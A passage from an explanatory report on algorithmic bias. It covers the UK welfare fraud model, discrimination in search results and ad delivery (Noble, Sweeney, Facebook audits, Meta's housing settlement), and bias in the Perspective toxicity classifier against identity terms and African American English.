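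Caroline Selman of Public Law Project told Trendall that the low savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. The savings matter legally as well as financially, because proportionality is part of the British test for justifying indirect discrimination. DWP did not tell Trendall whether the savings had exceeded the tool's cost.

Public Law Project also says that the system discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. The 2025 figures support the complaint about older people much better than the one about disabled people, since claimants who reported an illness were flagged only 0.37 times as often as others. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias" and says that it scores almost a million requests a year. The published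 ratios show large disparities, but they can't establish how much of each one is unjustified. The group's criticism of DWP's secrecy is better supported. It reports that the department went to court to keep details of the model's data risks from the public.

### Developments in 2026

In April 2026 Trendall reported that DWP would describe the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment" later in the year. DWP's permanent secretary wrote to Parliament about that assessment on 10 July, and the Public Accounts Committee published the correspondence on 3 September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

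The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who stayed in the UK after Brexit, had meanwhile looked into the disparity by nationality. It decided to take no further action, as set out in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (6 August 2026). IMA staff had seen classified information from DWP and were satisfied that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor in the model. The IMA concluded that EU citizens were at no greater risk of disadvantage.

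That conclusion is hard to reconcile with DWP's own finding that the model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often. EU citizens may have fared better than other non-UK nationals, or the IMA may not have considered being flagged a disadvantage. The public can't check whether the IMA's assurance covers proxies for nationality.

Members of Parliament have had little more success in getting figures. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The minister, Lilian Greenwood, replied that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the rates (Spencer and Greenwood, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Her answer may be technically correct, since the advances model sends requests for payment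 to staff for review, but she avoided the question of how the model's flags affect different groups.

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that DWP was also testing an AI model to help choose existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that DWP uses these reviews to check whether claimants are getting too much or too little Universal Credit. DWP says that staff will make all the decisions, but researchers warn that some claimants could be disadvantaged.

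## Search results and online adverts

Someone who is never shown a job advert has no way of knowing they missed it, whereas a welfare claimant flagged by a fraud model may at least notice that a payment is late. Search engines and advertising platforms constantly make small decisions about what to show each person, and outsiders can find a pattern in them only by running many searches, or buying many adverts, and counting the results.

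### How ranking picks up prejudice

A search engine scores each page for a query and shows the highest-scoring pages first. Google's original method, PageRank, treated a link as a vote. Roughly speaking, each page divided its score equally among the pages it linked to, so a page with a score of 6 and three links gave 2 to each. Search engines have since added many other signals, including which results people click.

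Links and clicks reflect what people do online, including what they do out of prejudice. If thousands of pornographic sites use the phrase "black girls" and link to one another, they can rise in the results for that phrase even though no programmer wrote a rule about Black girls. People often click the first result because it is first, and a search engine that doesn't correct for this will treat their clicks as evidence that the page belongs there, which can entrench the order. Welfare inspections can create similar feedback.

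Advertisers typically bid for the chance to reach a user and pay only if the user clicks, so the platform favours adverts with a high bid and a high predicted chance of a click. Suppose a company bids $1 per click for a job advert, and the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1.5% of women will click. Each showing is then worth an average of 2 cents to the platform for a man and 1.5 cents for a woman. If the best rival advert is worth 1.8 cents for either, the job advert wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women. Real bids vary, so the split is rarely that complete, but a small difference in click rates can still cause a large difference in who sees the advert, even if the predictions are correct for both sexes.

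### Noble's searches

Safiya Noble, an information scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, brought this problem to a wide audience with her book *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018). In 2011 she had searched Google for "black girls" and found pornography on the first page of results. The book compares the results for Black girls with those for White girls and argues that search engines treat White people as the norm while repeating demeaning ideas about Black, Latina and Asian women.

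Noble had spent fifteen years in advertising and marketing, and she explains the results largely in commercial terms. Google blamed its results on the people who wrote web pages and the people who searched for them, and its policy was to let the algorithm rank lawful pages without intervening. She replies that Google already let advertisers pay to appear above the algorithm's choices, so it could also keep slurs and pornography off the first page. She wants governments to regulate search, and doubts that hiring more women and minority engineers would solve the problem.

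Noble's most serious example is a search for "black on white crimes", which led to racist misinformation from White supremacist sources. She believes that such material influenced Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015.

By the time the book came out, Google had changed its algorithm, and a search for "black girls" usually gave different results. The change supports Noble's claim that Google could act. Her evidence is also hard to check, because results vary with the date, the place and sometimes the user's history. In 2018 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers publicly criticised the book because a search suggested in its blurb did not produce the results Noble described. The institute's historian later admitted that he had not read the book, and apologised.

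A later search with different results does not refute an earlier one. But critics can fairly object that the author chose a few searches rather than taking a systematic sample. The searches prove that a Black girl could have seen those results, which is itself a problem, but not how common such results were across other searches.

### Women in pictures of occupations

Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) took a more systematic approach in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*. They started with occupations from official US labour statistics and dropped those with ambiguous names or whose pictures mostly showed workers with clients, which left 45. In July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 Google images for each occupation, and three people labelled every picture.

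A statistical model in one study of image search results predicts that when half the workers in an occupation are women, about 45% of the pictures will show women. The study also found some evidence that pictures exaggerate existing imbalances, though it fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In jobs dominated by men, both effects lower the share of women shown. In jobs dominated by women, they roughly cancel out, so the pictures come close to the real proportion.

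Raters also found pictures of people who went against a job's stereotype less professional and more inappropriate. Kay and colleagues call this the "sexy construction worker problem", because the women in their construction pictures tended to be sexualised caricatures who almost certainly did not do the job. The order of results can also matter. In a Pew Research Center study of more than 100 occupations, the first man generally appeared in the second picture and the first woman often not until the fourth, according to the Valley News.

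Kay and colleagues tested whether the mix of women and men in image results affects people's beliefs about jobs. They asked people to estimate the share of women in various jobs, then two weeks later showed them a set of pictures with an altered gender mix and asked again. The results imply that replacing a page of men with a page of women would raise the average estimate by about 7 percentage points. People's first estimates were fairly accurate, and their second estimates mostly stayed close to the first.

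A much larger study found a gap of similar size in the pictures themselves. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) used new accounts with no search history to collect the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories, such as "banker" and "neighbour". They could match 685 of the categories to official employment figures. On a scale from −1 (only women) to 1 (only men), the workforce in these occupations averaged 0.08 and the pictures 0.15. Women therefore made up about 46% of the average occupation and about 42% of its pictures.

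The team also reports that pictures are more biased than text. Across all the categories they could compare, the average score was 0.14 for Google's pictures and 0.03 for articles in Google News. This comparison is less secure because text has no faces to count. The researchers instead measured how closely a category's name was associated with words like "she" and "he", then rescaled the results to run from −1 to 1, so the same number may not mean the same amount of bias in pictures and text. Other ways of scaling gave similar results.

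Their experiment avoids this difficulty. They asked 423 Americans to look up pictures of occupations, news text about occupations, or unrelated things such as apples, and then to say which gender they associated with each job. Those who looked up pictures gave more strongly gendered answers, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reading news text made no measurable difference. The difference was much larger for some jobs. The text group rated "model" at −0.32, and the picture group at −0.62.

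### National inequality and hiring judgements

Search results also differ between countries. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for "person" in the local language, first from 37 countries and three months later from 52. About 90% of the people pictured in the results for Hungary and Turkey were men, while results for Iceland and Finland showed roughly equal numbers of men and women.

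They compared these shares with an index that covers women's pay and work, education, health and political power. More unequal countries tended to have more men in their results. The correlation was 0.5 in the larger set, so inequality statistically accounts for about a quarter of the variation between countries. Google's ranking may not have caused the pattern, because the local web may contain more pictures of men. The results were also unstable. For the 30 countries in both rounds, the two sets of figures correlated at only 0.6, so a single search is weak evidence.

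In an experiment, 130 Americans saw pictures of people in four jobs that few of them would know, including peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). The pictures for each job showed either nine men for every woman or equal numbers of men and women. Participants then chose between a male and a female applicant, and picked the woman about 24 percentage points more often after seeing the balanced pictures.

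This effect is far bigger than the one in the study by Kay and colleagues, probably because the jobs were unfamiliar. Most people know roughly how many nurses are women, but they know nothing about perukers, so participants had only the pictures to judge from. Real employers know the jobs they are hiring for and have much more information about an applicant than a photograph.

### Age, and a chatbot that writes CVs

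In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) compared how old women and men appear online. Women appeared younger than men across nearly 1.4 million pictures and videos from Google, Wikipedia, YouTube and other sites, although US census figures show no systematic age difference between working women and working men.

Some of this evidence concerns celebrities, whose true ages are on record. Women on the film website IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than men, but that gap may reflect whom film studios hire more than how websites choose pictures. The comparison by industry is more informative, because the census recorded women in production and service work as older than men in every year examined, while Google's pictures showed the men as older.

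In another experiment, participants searched for a picture of someone in a given job and then guessed the average age of people who do it. Those who picked a woman guessed 1.75 years lower than a control group that had seen no such pictures, while those who picked a man guessed 0.64 years higher. But participants chose their own pictures, and someone who already thought of a job as mostly done by young women may have been more likely to pick a picture of a woman.

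In June 2024, the team also had ChatGPT, running the small model GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 CVs for applicants with male or female names. On average, the women in these CVs were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. The researchers then had ChatGPT score the CVs out of 100. Older applicants tended to score higher, and each extra year of age added about 0.04 points more to men's scores than to women's, or little more than one point over thirty years. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men. These figures may not hold for the far stronger models OpenAI has since released.

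The test is still relevant to search because many people now ask chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine. A user looking at a page of a hundred pictures can notice that nearly all of them show men, but can't see such a pattern in a single generated answer. An auditor has to ask the same question many times to find it.

### What should the results match?

These studies mostly use the workforce as the standard, as does *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025), which compares fictional workers invented by four language models with official US figures for 41 occupations. Kay and colleagues describe three options for search engines without picking one. A search engine could keep exaggerating stereotypes, which users may like, since they rate results more highly when the pictures fit the stereotype. It could instead match the workforce, or show women and men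 in equal numbers.

Suppose women hold 20% of the jobs in some occupation. Search results that match the workforce would show 20 women in 100 pictures, and results with equal numbers would show 50. Based on Kay and colleagues' estimate, moving from 20 to 50 would raise a viewer's guess about women's share of the job by only about two percentage points. Balanced pictures would therefore make viewers' guesses only slightly less accurate, at least in the short term, but they would also do little to change minds.

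The current makeup of the workforce seems the right standard for a user who wants to know what an occupation looks like now. It is a poor standard for a teacher choosing a picture for a careers leaflet, because it passes on the effects of past exclusion, as accurate hiring models can. For a search such as "person", the natural standard is the general population. About half of all people are women, so results that are 90% men are wrong on any reading. No proportion would have been right for Noble's search, because the fault was in the kind of page that came up, so counting faces can test only part of her argument.

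### Arrest adverts beside names

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard, found that a search for her name brought up an advert suggesting that she had been arrested. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records and had no arrest record for her in its database. A search for Kristen Sparrow, a woman who did have an arrest record in the database, brought up no Instant Checkmate advert.

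In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Sweeney tested whether this was a pattern. She took first names that earlier research had shown to be given mostly to Black or mostly to White babies, and found 2,184 real people online with those names. In autumn 2012 she searched for each full name on Google.com and on Reuters.com, which also carried adverts supplied by Google.

| | Names given mostly to Black babies | Names given mostly to White babies |
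|---|---|---|
| Full names searched | 835 | 1,349 |
| Instant Checkmate adverts on Reuters.com | 488 | 638 |
| Of these, adverts with the word "arrest" | 291 (60%) | 308 (48%) |
| Instant Checkmate adverts on Google.com | 366 | 66 |
| Of these, adverts suggesting an arrest record | 335 (92%) | 53 (80%) |

An advert on Reuters.com was 25% more likely to mention arrest if the name searched was typically Black. Sweeney also applied the four-fifths rule from US employment law, treating a neutral advert as the favourable outcome. Black names got neutral adverts at 77% of the rate for White names on Reuters.com and 40% on Google.com, so both sites would have failed if the rule had covered adverts. Dustin, a typically White name, was among the exceptions, with the word "arrest" appearing in 81% of its adverts on Reuters.com.

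Her percentages are shares of the adverts shown. The gap is wider when measured as a share of the names searched, especially on Google.com, where about 40% of the Black names and 4% of the White names brought up an advert suggesting an arrest. The sample may explain some of this difference. The White people in it tended to be more prominent online, and 16 of the 31 White first names drew no Instant Checkmate adverts on Google.com.

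The company said it had given Google the same texts for groups of last names, without regard to first names. If so, clicks are a plausible explanation. An advertiser can supply several texts, and software can learn which one people click most for a given search. If people searching for Black names clicked "Arrested?" slightly more often, the software would show that text more often beside those names. Sweeney's data can't show whether the fault lay with the company, Google or the people searching.

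### How paired adverts isolate the platform's part

Researchers can rule out the advertiser as a cause of discrimination by placing adverts themselves. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues spent over $8,500 on Facebook adverts to find out who would see them. They ran the adverts at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and changed only the content.

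More women than men may be using Facebook when the paired adverts run, and shops may be bidding heavily to reach those women, but both factors affect the two adverts equally. If one advert still reaches mostly men and the other mostly women, the cause must be either Facebook's prediction of who will be interested or the reactions of the first people who see each advert.

To separate these two causes, the team made some pictures more than 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but software could still read the image. Adverts with hidden stereotypically male pictures still reached a different audience from those with hidden stereotypically female pictures. Viewers could not have been reacting to the hidden pictures, so Facebook's software must have been classifying them and steering the adverts accordingly.

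Race was harder to measure, because Facebook reports an advert's audience by sex and region but not by race. The team used North Carolina's voter records, which list race, to build target audiences in which a person's region indicated their race. In one audience, everyone from the Raleigh area was White and everyone from the Charlotte area was Black. Another audience reversed this, so that the team could distinguish differences between races from differences between regions.

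The job adverts all had the same targeting. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% White for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs with taxi companies. The audiences for housing adverts also varied, from about 51% to over 72% Black.

An advert's budget alone could also skew its audience. When the team ran the same advert with different daily budgets, men made up more than 55% of its audience at the lowest budgets and less than 45% at the highest. This is probably because women cost more to reach, so an advert with a small budget loses more of the auctions for them. A small employer could therefore advertise mostly to men without knowing it.

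The paired adverts were for different jobs, so they can't rule out the possibility that fewer women want to work in the lumber industry or have the experience for it. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann addressed this in 2021 by pairing adverts for the same kind of job at companies with different workforces. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and at Instacart, whose drivers are more often women. Facebook showed the Domino's advert to a larger share of men, although the qualifications were the same, while LinkedIn showed no such skew.

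### The US housing case and Meta's correction

American law has long banned discrimination in housing adverts. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica bought Facebook housing adverts that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". Facebook at first removed some of the options for excluding users this way. In 2019, to settle several lawsuits, it stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, sex or postcode.

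These changes restricted what advertisers could choose, but not how Facebook's own software then chose who saw the adverts. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused the company that year of "encouraging, enabling, and causing" housing discrimination, partly through how it delivered adverts. Facebook replied that the department had no evidence about delivery, but the paired adverts soon provided some.

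In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and settled with it the same day. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, which aims for a form of demographic parity. Variance here means the difference in demographic makeup between the people who could have seen an advert and the people Facebook showed it to. If women are half of the eligible audience but receive 62% of the views, the variance by sex is 12 percentage points.

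Once enough people have seen a housing advert, Meta's system compares them with the audience eligible to see it and adjusts the advert's bids to bring the two groups closer. Meta doesn't record race, so it estimates the racial mix from surnames and postcodes. The remedy relies on the kind of information that American developers usually keep out of their software. By the end of 2023, Meta had to reduce the difference between the two groups to 10 points or less by sex for 91.7% of the housing adverts covered, and by estimated race for 81%.

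*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) criticises the terms of the settlement and reports tests of the system with real adverts. One complaint is that the settlement calculates variance from views instead of people. If 900 men see an advert a total of 1,000 times and 400 women also see it a total of 1,000 times, the variance is zero, although 69% of the people reached are men.

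The settlement also lets Meta reduce a gap by showing an advert to fewer people in the group that sees it more. If an advert for a flat reaches 600 men and 400 women, Meta could close the gap by cutting the number of men to 400, without showing the advert to any more women. Meta may also apply the system only to small advertisers.

In the tests, the system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person. Advertisers bore that cost, so those with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The researchers' own method lowered the cost and showed the adverts to more people in every group, which is evidence that making an audience fairer does not have to make it smaller.

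The settlement was due to run until June 2026. It required changes only to how housing adverts were delivered, and it did not resolve whether skewed delivery is unlawful when no advertiser asked for it.

### The Dutch and French decisions

Two European equality bodies considered that question for job adverts in 2025. The campaign group Global Witness had bought Facebook job adverts in several countries without targeting either sex, and found that Facebook showed some overwhelmingly to men and others to women. Global Witness and women's organisations took the results to the authorities in the Netherlands and France.

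In February the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta was making a prohibited distinction by sex when it showed job adverts to Dutch users. In the autumn France's Défenseur des droits, an independent official who handles discrimination complaints, concluded that the delivery of job adverts on Facebook amounted to indirect discrimination. Neither decision is binding, so Meta can't be fined for ignoring them, but complainants can cite them in court.

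## Perspective, the toxicity classifier

Newspapers and social media companies receive far more comments than their moderators can read, and many use a classifier to find the abusive ones. For most of the past decade the standard choice was Perspective, a free service from Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. A website sent it a comment and got back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Each website set its own threshold and decided whether to delete comments that scored above it or review them first.

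Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026) that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that its users included the New York Times and Vox Media. Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI has advanced and there is now less demand for a standalone tool. Jigsaw is not helping users move to another tool.

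### How an ordinary word becomes a sign of abuse

Perspective learned from comments labelled by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Jigsaw has published much of this data, including about 160,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles and about two million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. The crowdworkers read the comments without knowing who had written them. Jigsaw's public definition says a toxic comment is both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the crowdworkers' instructions let them call a comment toxic if it was either.

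Early versions gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), a team at Jigsaw, explained why in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. In their Wikipedia training data, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, 100,000 comments would divide up like this:

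| | With "gay" | Without "gay" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 288 | 9,312 | 9,600 |
| Harmless | 212 | 90,188 | 90,400 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

So 58% of the comments with the word "gay" are toxic, compared with 9% of the rest. A simple classifier could start from the overall odds of toxicity and adjust them for each word. "Gay" is almost 13 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, so the classifier would multiply the odds by almost 13 when it finds the word. If the other words in "I am a gay man" are neutral, the classifier would give the sentence a 58% chance of being toxic, which exceeds a threshold of 50%.

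Even if the crowdworkers labeled every comment in this example correctly, the classifier would still treat the word as a sign of abuse, because people on those pages mostly used it abusively. Jigsaw's classifier was a neural network, which can learn that a word's meaning depends on context, but the data contained too few harmless uses for it to learn the difference.

### Measuring bias with template sentences

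Dixon and colleagues tested for this with template sentences such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …". They filled the gap with each of 51 identity terms, which produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Whether a sentence is toxic doesn't depend on the term, so any difference in the results comes from how the classifier treats that word. The reporters who tested Rotterdam's welfare model used the same idea when they changed one trait at a time.

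The team then calculated the false positive rate, the share of harmless sentences wrongly flagged, for all the sentences together (FPR) and for those containing each term t (FPRₜ). They added up the differences, ignoring whether each was positive or negative:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

Suppose three terms each appear in the same number of harmless sentences, and the classifier wrongly flags 30% of the sentences with the first term and 6% of those with each of the others. The overall rate is 14%, so the three terms differ from it by 16, 8 and 8 percentage points, for a total score of 32. A classifier that wrongly flagged every term at the same rate would score zero. The same calculation with false negative rates shows whether the classifier misses more abuse of some groups than of others.

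### Three versions of AUC

Error rates depend on the threshold, and Perspective's users chose their own. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), also from Jigsaw, proposed measures that don't require a threshold. They are based on AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

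An ordinary AUC can hide bias against a group. Imagine eight comments with these scores:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that mention gay people | 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.9 |
| Other comments | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.55 and 0.7 |

A threshold of 0.7 would perfectly separate the toxic comments about gay people from the harmless ones, and 0.4 would do the same for the other comments. But no single threshold works for all eight, because a harmless comment about gay people scores 0.6 and a toxic comment about something else scores 0.55. Borkan and colleagues therefore calculate AUC three times, using a different mixture of comments each time. They call the comments about the group the subgroup and all others the background.

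| Measure | Toxic comments from | Harmless comments from | Result here | A low value means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | 1 | The classifier can't tell abuse from harmless talk about the group |
| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) | Background | Subgroup | 0.75 | Harmless comments about the group score too high, so false positives are likely |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) | Subgroup | Background | 1 | Abuse that mentions the group scores too low, so the classifier is likely to miss it |

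The BPSN AUC is 0.75 because three of the four possible pairs are in the right order. In Perspective's first version, the subgroup AUC for template sentences with the word "homosexual" was 0.98, so anyone who tested only those sentences would have found almost nothing wrong. The BPSN AUC was 0.43, worse than guessing, which means that a harmless sentence with the word usually scored higher than a toxic sentence without it.

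### The repair and its limits

Dixon and colleagues repaired their classifier by adding harmless examples. Adding 2,500 harmless comments containing "gay" to the 100,000 comments above would lower the toxic share of comments with that word from 58% to 9.6%, the same as for comments in general. The team took its examples from Wikipedia articles, which it assumed were almost never abusive. A check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5% were harmless. Toxic comments tend to be short, so the team also balanced the data separately for each range of lengths.

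The researchers added 4,620 passages to the existing 127,820 comments. The false positive equality difference fell by 29%, and the equivalent figure for missed abuse fell by 16%. Adding the same number of random passages did not help, so the improvement came from the choice of examples, not the amount of data. The AUC on ordinary comments fell only from 0.960 to 0.959. Unlike Amsterdam's attempt to reweight its welfare data, this repair did not create an obvious new problem.

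Jigsaw used the method on Perspective itself. Between the first and sixth versions, the BPSN AUC on template sentences rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". But Borkan and colleagues also compared harmless sentences with each other and found little improvement. A harmless sentence with "gay" scored higher than a random harmless sentence without it about 98% of the time in the first version and 97% in the sixth. Most of these sentences now scored below the toxic ones, which is enough for a website that only deletes comments above a high threshold, but a website that sorts all its comments by score would still put them near the top.

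The classifier had more difficulty with real comments than with templates. The team had crowdworkers label 1.8 million comments for toxicity and 450,000 of those for the groups they mentioned. On comments of under 100 characters, the sixth version was clearly better than the first for most groups. Across comments of all lengths, the difference was much smaller. Results did not improve for comments about Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had not added any harmless examples. The method only corrects how the classifier treats words that someone thinks to put on the list, and it is awkward to apply to words like "black" and "white", which often have nothing to do with people.

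A biased score can harm different people depending on how a website uses it. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a website whose moderators read every comment before publication, starting with the highest toxicity scores. Harmless comments containing "gay" would then appear sooner, and other commenters would wait longer.

### African American English

These measures test how a classifier treats comments *about* a group. Starting in 2019, researchers also tested how classifiers treat comments written *by* members of a group. Most of this work was on African American English, a rule-governed variety of English spoken by many Black Americans.

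In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give an example in which Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although speakers of African American English understand the second sentence as harmless. Most of their evidence, however, comes from classifiers they trained on two public sets of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. One set has about 25,000 tweets, labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and the other has about 100,000, labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

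The classifier trained on the smaller set labeled 46% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English more typical of White Americans. For the classifier trained on the larger set, the corresponding error rates for the label "abusive" were 26% and 4.5%. The team also ran both classifiers on 5.4 million tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. Tweets by Black users were about 1.5 times as likely as those by White users to be labeled offensive or abusive.

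In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) repeated the exercise with five sets of training data. They trained a simple classifier on each set and ran the classifiers on tweets by people who mostly used language associated with Black Americans or with White Americans. The table shows one label from each set.

| Who labelled the training data | Label | Black-associated tweets | White-associated tweets | Ratio |
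|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | Sexist | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexist | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| A research team | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Black-associated tweets were flagged at a higher rate in nine of the eleven comparisons and at a lower rate in one, while the remaining comparison showed no difference. The activists' labels also produced a gap, so choosing more careful labellers may not be enough. The comparisons use shares of all tweets, so they measure demographic parity. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the team could not calculate how many of the flags were wrong.

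Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dias Oliva and colleagues of drag queens' accounts as evidence that Perspective also disproportionately flags posts by LGBT people and reclaimed slurs.

### What annotators know and believe

To examine whether crowdworkers' labels caused the dialect gap, Sap and colleagues tested whether changing what workers knew about a tweet would change how they labeled it. They used 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of workers. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat dialect as a hint about the author's race. The third had to consider the author's likely race directly. All the workers answered whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone.

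| Share answering "yes" for tweets in African American English | Tweet only | Told dialect | Told to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to me | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the drops are statistically significant except the one from 26.9% to 23.2%. The experiment is good evidence that the labels depend on context that crowdworkers don't normally get, but weaker evidence that the lower figures are right. Three-quarters of the workers were White, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

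For a later study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their own beliefs. Some questions measured what the researchers call racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists. People who scored higher on these gave anti-Black posts lower racism ratings, with a correlation of −0.57. They were also more likely to rate African American English as toxic, as were more conservative annotators. Black annotators found the anti-Black posts only slightly more offensive than White annotators did, with average ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 on a five-point scale.

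The first study used only 15 hand-picked posts, but a second study with 571 posts and 173 people found the same pattern for anti-Black posts. Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs than to those of people who scored low. This doesn't mean that Jigsaw's crowdworkers held such beliefs, because a classifier that relies on swear words and slurs will also give a low score to a politely worded racist post.

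### What did the dialect studies measure?

Almost none of the tweets in these studies came with a record of the author's dialect, so the researchers inferred it with a model by Blodgett and colleagues, who had matched tweets sent from known locations with census data on the racial makeup of the neighbourhood. The model learned which words were common in tweets from Black neighbourhoods and used them to estimate how likely a new tweet was to be in African American English. The 2019 studies assigned a tweet or an author to a group if the estimate was at least 80%.

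Estimating dialect from words is a problem when the classifier under test also relies on words. If tweets from Black neighbourhoods contain more swearing, the dialect model may count swearing as a sign of dialect, and some of the correlation between dialect and flags will then be due to swearing. In Davidson and colleagues' data, a reclaimed form of a racial slur appeared in 2.25% of the Black-associated tweets and 0.15% of the White-associated ones. They were aware of the problem, and when they compared only tweets that contained the same keyword, the gaps mostly shrank but did not disappear. The survey data on race are the best answer to the objection because they don't depend on the dialect model and still show a gap, though a smaller one.

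The labels are a bigger problem. Calculating a false positive rate requires knowing which tweets are harmless, and these studies argue that the labels mark some harmless tweets as offensive. Suppose crowdworkers call 300 of 1,000 tweets in African American English offensive, but 100 of those are really harmless. A classifier flags 80 of these 100, along with 105 of the 700 tweets that the crowdworkers called harmless. The measured false positive rate is 105 out of 700, or 15%, but the true rate is 185 out of 800, or 23%. If crowdworkers labeled too many tweets in the dialect as offensive, the published rates are probably too low.

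Some of these figures also rest on very little data. In the test portion of the smaller set of tweets, 97% of those in African American English were labeled toxic and only 49 were not, so the 46% false positive rate probably comes from a few dozen tweets. The set's creators had collected tweets by searching for words from a list of hate speech terms, so it was not a representative sample of how people write.

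In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which features of the dialect cause the flags. They trained two classifiers on the same two sets of tweets. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets in African American English with milder words of similar meaning, and scored both versions. The share of tweets flagged as hateful, abusive or offensive fell by roughly 20 to 30%. They also sorted tweets by four kinds of grammar typical of the dialect, and found similar results for each kind. Word choice therefore seems to matter much more than grammar. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated the swear-word test in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* and broadly confirmed the result, but the size of the effect depended on how they chose the replacement words.

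Harris and colleagues reworded only tweets in African American English. Removing swear words from White people's tweets would presumably reduce flags too, so the drop in flags does not show how much of the gap between the groups comes from swearing.

If swearing did explain most of the disparity, the classifier would arguably be doing its job on one of the two sets of tweets, where the definition of "offensive" covers any text with profanity, harmful or not. The fault would lie in the choice of target, as it did with the American health algorithm. A children's website that bans all swearing could justify using such a classifier, but if a website's moderators used it to protect people from abuse, they would silence harmless conversation, and would do so more often to Black users.

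### Repairing the classifier or the labels

It is difficult to correct for dialect by adding harmless examples, because there is no short list of words to balance. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) tried adversarial training instead. An encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers. From these numbers, a classifier predicts whether the tweet is abusive, and a second program, the adversary, predicts whether it is in African American English. Training adjusts the encoder so that the classifier does well and the adversary does no better than chance. If this worked perfectly, the numbers would contain no information about dialect for the classifier to use.

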